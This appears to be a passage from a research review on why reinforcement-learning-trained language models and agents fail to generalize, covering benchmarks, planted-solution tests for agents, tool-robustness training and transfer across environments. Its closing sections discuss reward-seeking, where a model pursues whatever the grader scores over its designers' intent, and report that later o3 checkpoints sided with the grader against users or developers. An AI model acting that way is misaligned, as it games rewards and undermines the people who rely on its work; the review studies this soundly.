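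Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, tested more directly whether a model follows the rules in its prompt. They used Llama-3.2-Vision-11B and rewarded correct results instead of using human feedback. In a card game, the model had to combine four cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king each counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test prompt. In a navigation task, the model trained with compass directions such as "north" and then had to use directions such as "left".

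Chu and colleagues took a model that had already had some supervised training and gave it either reinforcement learning or more supervised training:

| Test with new rules | Starting model | After reinforcement learning | After more supervised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Card game, images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
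| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

The card-game scores are the percentage of games solved, and the navigation scores are the percentage of correct steps. More supervised training left the model almost unable to navigate under the new rule, even though the prompt stated the rule. Reinforcement learning improved every score, but the model still solved at most 15% of the card games.

During reinforcement learning, a program checked the model's answers, and the model could then revise them. Chu and colleagues found that allowing more revisions improved performance under new rules, so practice in correcting mistakes may explain part of the gain. They also found the initial supervised training necessary because it taught the model to answer in a consistent format.

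The advantage of reinforcement learning over supervised training may depend on the data as well as the method. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) proposes closing the gap by filtering the supervised training data. It also cites earlier evidence that relatively small models can learn to reason better from a stronger model's answers than from reinforcement learning.

In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) prove an upper limit on the gap between performance on the training data and on new data. The limit is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples, so four times as much data halves it. The proof assumes that the reward is a linear function of a set of features and that the data covers those features well enough. A limit of this kind normally applies to new prompts from the same source, not to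 changed rules or formats.

### Frontier models on easy questions

The best current models are much more capable than those in these experiments, but they still make mistakes on simple questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average consistency score, which requires correct answers across repeated tries and variants, was 85.8%. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest consistency score, 92.4%. The weakest of the 18 models scored less than 20%.

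Random errors alone would produce some of this drop. A model that is right 97% of the time, with random errors, will answer four questions in a row correctly 89% of the time, so a lower consistency score doesn't necessarily mean that changing the question caused the errors. Kelly and colleagues also built the groups from questions that at least one of five models had gotten wrong, so the results don't show how often models fail on easy questions in general.

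The exam measures how fragile a model's performance is, but it can't show whether reinforcement learning is responsible. It tests finished models, whose abilities come from pretraining, supervised training and reinforcement learning together. To isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, researchers would need to ask a model the same questions before and after that stage. Aissi and colleagues made this kind of comparison and found that the internal representations were already sensitive to format before reinforcement learning.

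The type of error also suggests other causes. Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with images than with text. A model that miscounts mugs may be using the picture but failing to see it clearly. *HumanSightBench* (2026) found a similar weakness with 2,876 visual questions that people can answer. The best of eight models answered only 65.6% of them correctly in at least one of three tries. *HumanSightBench* cautions that answers alone don't reveal why a model was wrong, or prove that it looked at the relevant part of the image when it was right.

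## Language-model agents: unexpected observations and randomized training

In most tests, a language model gives one answer to one prompt. A language-model *agent* instead repeatedly calls a tool, such as a command line or a web page, reads the output and chooses its next call. The output can contain information the agent could not have predicted, as a new screen in a game can. This makes such agents the language models most similar to programs that play Atari games.

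Language-model agents also train in largely deterministic environments. A coding task usually starts from the same files, and the same commands usually give the same results, so a sequence that worked once will tend to work again, as in Atari. The risk is that the agent reads the task, follows a routine and looks only for the results it expects.

### Leaving the answer where an agent will find it

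Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, tested whether agents act on useful information they were not looking for. They put a complete solution to each task into the environment, then counted how often the agent came across the solution and how often it used it. The agent counted as using the solution if one of its commands referred to the solution, for example to read or run it.

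Task solutions were made available to agents in three benchmarks. Terminal-Bench consists of varied command-line tasks, SWE-Bench Verified of real software problems to fix, and AppWorld of everyday jobs in simulated apps, such as managing email. In the first two, the solution was in a file called "solution.sh" in the agent's working folder. In AppWorld, it was available through an extra command, documented as one that "returns the complete solution to this task".

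The table shows the percentage of runs in which each agent saw the solution, followed by the percentage in which it used it:

| Model | Terminal-Bench | SWE-Bench Verified | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 81% → 37% | 98% → 17% | 98% → 0.5% |
| GLM-4.7 | 79% → 50% | 53% → 6% | 100% → 0.3% |
| Command A Reasoning, fine-tuned on command-line tasks | 80% → 50% | 94% → 15% | 91% → 6% |

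In the first two benchmarks, an agent counted as having seen the solution even if only the file's name appeared in a list of files. The AppWorld agents saw a description of what the command did and still almost never called it. For gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the planted solutions raised the success rate by 11.4 percentage points on Terminal-Bench, but by 2.6 on AppWorld and 1.0 on SWE-Bench. All three models are well behind today's strongest agents.

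### What makes agents more likely to use it

Engländer and colleagues then varied the set-up for gpt-oss-120b:

| Change | Benchmark | Runs that used the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning effort from low to medium to high | Terminal-Bench | 11% → 28% → 37% |
| Instructions to explore and to investigate every file | Terminal-Bench | 23% → 37% |
| A dedicated file-editing tool in addition to the command line | SWE-Bench | 16% → 8% |
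| A file name that says "solution to this specific task, read this first" | SWE-Bench | 8% → 7% |

In the Terminal-Bench runs in the first table, the agents were already instructed to investigate every file, but they still failed to use the solution in about half to almost two thirds of their runs.

Engländer and colleagues report that the settings that make agents most curious also give the best results on the original benchmarks. This is true of the instructions, which raised success on the original Terminal-Bench from 40.0% to 44.5%. But the editing tool raised success on SWE-Bench while making agents less likely to use the planted solution. A good routine can therefore improve benchmark results more than attention to surprises does.

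Training data also affected how many tasks the agents solved and how often they used the planted solution. Engländer and colleagues fine-tuned copies of Command A Reasoning on either AppWorld tasks or a broader set of command-line tasks. On the original AppWorld, the AppWorld-trained model solved 43.8% of tasks on a single try, compared with 34.7% for the broadly trained model. With ten tries per task, the broadly trained model was slightly ahead, at 64.3% compared with 62.0%. The AppWorld-trained model gained much less from extra tries, which suggests that its attempts were more alike. It also used the planted solution less often, in 3.7% of runs compared with 6.3%.

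Engländer and colleagues suspect the cause is training in which tool outputs always fit the plan. An expert demonstration rarely includes a result that makes the expert change the plan, so a model can imitate it without learning to notice such results. They tried three ways of adding surprises to the supervised training, including removing files partway through a task, but none made agents more likely to use the solution.

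### Did the agents have a good reason to ignore it?

An agent might deliberately ignore a planted answer because using an answer file in a test looks like cheating, or because a file from an unknown source could be a trap in real work. To check this, Engländer and colleagues had GLM-4.7 classify the reasoning that gpt-oss-120b and GLM-4.7 wrote in the three turns after they saw a solution they never used. The classifier found no reasoning that expressed suspicion of a trap. In at most 4.9% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark, the agent wrote that it preferred its own approach. On SWE-Bench, the reasoning in more than 96% of these runs never mentioned the solution.

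This is good evidence against an openly stated refusal, but a model's written reasoning may leave out some of its reasons. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b mentioned the file and then moved on in 44.6% of the cases, which could mean that it missed the file's relevance or chose not to use it. The classifier was also one of the models under test, although the researchers checked 50 of its decisions by hand and found the supporting evidence correct.

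In another test, the researchers sent gpt-oss-120b a message when it first saw the file, asking whether anything it had observed could be relevant. Use of the solution rose from 37% to 53%. When the task told the agent to run the file, it did so in 95% of runs. The agent was clearly able to use the solution, but the instruction also gave it permission, so this result doesn't rule out that it had avoided the file on purpose in the other runs. The effect of reasoning effort is better evidence against deliberate avoidance, because an agent that was holding back would be unlikely to use the file more after thinking longer.

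Current agents respond to information they request but are weak at responding to information they did not request. Without any planted solution, gpt-oss-120b solved 40% to 46% of the tasks on each benchmark, and it could hardly have repaired unfamiliar software without reading it. Engländer and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that current agents are "open-loop sequence generators".

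### Information that doesn't reach the action

A model can also take in an observation and still choose badly. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) studied this in Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-32B and GPT-OSS-20B. In one task, the model had 24 steps to reach a goal on a 5 by 5 grid with obstacles. It saw only the four neighboring cells, but its prompt also recorded the cells it had seen earlier. Qwen2.5-7B reached the goal in only 13% of episodes, and in 81% it got stuck at least once alternating between the same two actions.

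Luo and colleagues trained a *probe*, a simple function that estimates the value of each move from the model's internal state h:

V = Wh + b

V contains one number for each of the four directions. The correct value for each direction is minus the distance that would remain to the goal after moving that way, calculated from only the part of the map that the model had seen. The probe learns W and b from examples. If it ranks the moves correctly, the internal state contains the information needed to choose well.

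In 34% to 58% of the grid decisions, depending on the model, the probe identified the best move but the model chose a worse one. The reverse happened in less than 2%. In WebShop, a simulated online store, the probe was right and the model wrong in 40% to 44% of decisions, and the reverse happened in 8% to 13%.

The probe learned from the correct answers, so it may extract information that the model can't use. Its success therefore doesn't prove that the model had worked out the best move. To test this further, Luo and colleagues adjusted the model's internal state during the task, using changes that normally accompany differences in value. On 100 new grids, Qwen2.5-7B's success rate rose from 14% to 30%, and the other two models gained 6 and 9 percentage points. The average reward also rose for all three models in WebShop. These gains suggest that the adjusted part of the internal state influences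 the model's choices. In the grid, however, the system also replaced moves into known obstacles with better ones, which may account for some of the improvement.

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap between a model's written reasoning and its actions. Their models had 50 chances to press one of several buttons, each with a different average payout. UCB, a standard algorithm for this problem, scores each button by its average payout so far plus a bonus that is larger for buttons it has rarely tried, then presses the button with the highest score.

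Schmied and colleagues asked Gemma 2 27B to write out the algorithm, calculate the scores and act on them. The model identified the right button in its calculations 87% of the time. When it did, it pressed that button only 21% of the time and pressed the best button among those it had already tried 58% of the time. These two choices differ only when the right button is one the model has never pressed, so the model often worked out that it should try something new and then pressed a familiar button.

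The smallest model, Gemma 2 2B, tended to copy the past actions in its input and neglect the rewards recorded beside them. When the record contained many repeats of one button, the model chose that button up to 96% of the time, even if its rewards were low.

Reinforcement learning reduced this habit. For histories with up to ten repeats, the share of copied actions fell from 70% to 35%, though it stayed high for longer runs. The trained model also tried more of the buttons. Schmied and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning narrows the gap between knowing and doing. But they measured that gap in the 27B model and trained only the 2B and 9B models on the buttons, so the evidence is indirect.

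### Tools that fail or mislead

Planted solutions test whether agents notice an unexpected opportunity. Agents also have to cope with unexpected problems, such as a tool that stops working. Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRobustBench*, point out that standard tests of tool use assume clear requests, unambiguous tools and predictable results. They took 199 tasks from five such tests and altered them in 22 ways, basing each alteration on a reported software problem or earlier research. They grouped the alterations by the part of the decision process they affect:

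| What changes | Example | Typical loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | A typing error in the user's request | Under 5 points |
| Available actions | A second tool with the same name but the wrong parameters | 10 to 20 points |
| Information about cost or speed | A slow tool with "Fast" in its name | About 40 points |
| Result of the action | The first tool call returns an error | About 30 points |

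They tested OpenAI's o4-mini and 20 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The o4-mini model lost 33 points with misleading cost or speed information and 28 when the first call failed. Larger models were more accurate on the original tasks but not consistently more robust. For example, LoopTool-32B lost 40 points after a failed call, while the 8B version lost 30. These results don't show how today's much stronger models would do.

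Typing errors had little effect, which shows that the models could handle messy text. They did much worse when a tool's name was misleading. Many chose a tool whose name suggested efficiency even though its description listed a higher cost. As in the GPT-2 experiments, the models relied on the cue that was easiest to use.

### Training on altered tools

Zhou and colleagues then applied domain randomization, as used in robotics, to tool use. They started with Qwen2.5-3B and ToolRL, an existing recipe for training models to use tools. They kept ToolRL's algorithm and settings but replaced its roughly 4,000 training examples with altered versions covering the first three groups in the table above. Training included no failed tool calls, so the failed calls in the test were a new kind of problem.

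The following accuracies come from the published scores for four versions of the same 3B model:

| Training | Original tasks | Misleading cost or speed information | First call fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 60.8% | 16.2% | 37.1% |
| Supervised, original examples | 59.8% | 15.5% | 2.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, original examples | 63.8% | 18.8% | 32.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, altered examples | 64.3% | 31.2% | 41.2% |

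After reinforcement learning on the original examples, the model lost 31.5 points when the first call failed. After training on the altered examples, it lost 23.1 points, about 27% less. But the base model had lost only 23.7 points, so much of the benefit came from avoiding a weakness that training on the original examples had introduced. That weakness was worst in the supervised version, which almost never recovered from a failed call.

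Zhou and colleagues attribute the improvement to persistence. After a failed call, the model trained on original examples gave up without making another call in 380 cases and made a wrong call in 428. The model trained on altered examples gave up in about 240 cases and made a wrong call in about 462. It tried again more often, and some of the extra attempts worked.

Retrying a call doesn't show that an agent understood the error. Repeating the call is usually the right response to a timeout, so an agent that always repeated its first call could do well on this test without reading the message. After a login error, telling the user might be more sensible, but an agent that does so without making another call gets no credit. A stronger test of feedback would include errors that require different responses.

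The gain on misleading information is easier to interpret. When Zhou and colleagues trained a model on only the first two groups of alterations, its accuracy with misleading cost or speed information was 23.0%, compared with 18.8% for the model trained on original examples. Including misleading information in a training set of the same size raised accuracy to 30.3%. Training on other alterations therefore helped a little, but training on misleading information helped more. Each test was a single request, whereas many agents make a long series of calls.

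### Which environments prepare an agent for others?

In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) asked which training environments best preserve an agent's ability in quite different environments, rather than in altered versions of the same task. They trained Llama-3.1-8B with reinforcement learning in one of four text environments at a time and tested it in the others. The environments were ALFWorld (household tasks), SciWorld (laboratory tasks), WebShop, and Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle). They first gave the model some supervised training because without it the model almost never succeeded in SciWorld.

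| Trained in | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 21.9% | 38.3% | 14.1% | 18.0% |
| SciWorld | 19.8% | 35.8% | 12.0% | – |
| Sokoban | 20.0% | 34.0% | – | 13.0% |
| WebShop | 17.0% | – | 9.0% | 13.8% |
| ALFWorld | – | 30.5% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Training raised an agent's success in its training environment by 20 to 61 percentage points and lowered it in every other environment. The realism of the training environment didn't predict the size of the drop. Training in Sokoban, an abstract puzzle, lowered success on laboratory tasks less than training in ALFWorld, whose household tasks are similar to the laboratory ones.

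Liu and colleagues found that the two best training environments had both fairly long observations and tasks that took many steps. Of the other two, WebShop had long observations but shorter tasks, and ALFWorld had longer tasks but the shortest observations. Liu and colleagues call this evidence indicative, but with only four environments, many other differences could explain the ranking.

One experiment tested the role of observations more directly by adding irrelevant text in about half of the training episodes. For example, an agent that has to slice an apple might also be told that the wall is blue. The tasks and rewards stayed the same, but the agent had to pick out the useful part of each observation. Compared with training without the extra text, combined success in the unseen environments was 7% higher after training in ALFWorld, 33% higher after WebShop and 6% higher after Sokoban.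 It was still lower than before reinforcement learning in eight of the nine comparisons.

The added text made observations both longer and more varied, so the experiment doesn't show which change helped. Either way, adding the text resembles randomizing the colors in a robot's simulator. An agent that learns to skip irrelevant text may also become more likely to skip something useful it didn't expect, such as a planted solution. Liu and colleagues did not test for this.

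Supervised training before reinforcement learning protected the skills that the supervised data covered but made others more likely to decline. The data did not include Sokoban, and the model's Sokoban score fell from 14.1% to 9.0% after reinforcement learning in WebShop. Without the supervised stage, the score barely changed, from 12.5% to 12.8%. Liu and colleagues also found that having the model reason step by step during training helped preserve its performance in new environments, though it did not always improve performance in the training environment.

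### What varied training selects for

More varied training makes a memorized routine less useful, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent will learn the intended goal. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework to explain why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments. One such strategy is *reward-seeking*, in which a model pursues whatever earns a high score instead of the task its designers intended.

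A trait can spread even if training never rewards it directly. Suppose an update multiplies the probability of each response by a factor w, which averages 1 across responses. Let z be 1 if a response has a certain trait and 0 if it doesn't. The change in how common the trait is equals the covariance of w and z:

Δ(average z) = Cov(w, z)

For example, two of four equally likely responses might have the trait. If the update multiplies their probabilities by 1.3 and 1.1, and the other two responses' probabilities by 0.9 and 0.7, the trait's frequency rises from 50% to 60%. The rise is the same whether the trait caused the higher rewards or only accompanied them.

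This is a form of the Price equation from evolutionary biology. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested the equation in a small artificial problem where the reward depended only on the quality of an action. A trait became more common when it was positively correlated with quality and less common when the correlation was negative. If no response had the trait, its frequency did not change.

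Variety in training environments matters because a general strategy can benefit from training in all of them, while a local routine benefits only from training in its own. In a hypothetical example, an agent has 1,000 updates divided equally among its environments. Each environment has its own local routine, which starts with a weight of 1. One general strategy works in every environment but starts with a weight of 0.001. Each update in an environment multiplies the weights of the general strategy and that environment's local routine by 1.01. The agent chooses between the two in proportion to their weights.

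| Environments | Updates for each local routine | Final use of the general strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 500 | 13% |
| 4 | 250 | 64% |
| 10 | 100 | 89% |
| 100 | 10 | 95% |

*Physics of RL* studies a related toy model and finds that enough variety can make reward-seeking dominant even when it starts out very rare. The rarer it is at the start, the more variety is needed.

Such models don't show which general strategy training will favor. Reading error messages, checking one's work and doing arithmetic are also useful in many environments, and the calculation above would be the same for any of them. Reward-seeking has an advantage over these skills only if it earns more reward or is easier to learn, which depends on the model being trained and on how well the rewards match the intended tasks.

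A reward-seeking agent would not be open-loop, because it would have to examine its environment closely to work out what the grader checks. It might well use a planted solution. Tests that show an agent responding to its observations therefore provide little evidence about what it is trying to achieve.

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI (2026) developed a test for reward-seeking using copies of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. They trained each copy on invented documents in which its grader favored one thing and another authority, such as its users or developers, wanted something else. Copies from later in the run sided more with the grader.

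This is evidence that reinforcement learning can strengthen reward-seeking, but it may not do so in every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on checkable answers. Both studies compared stages of training, so neither tested the prediction about variety. To test it, researchers could train copies of one model on few or many environments, with the same computing budget, and give each copy Højmark and colleagues' test.
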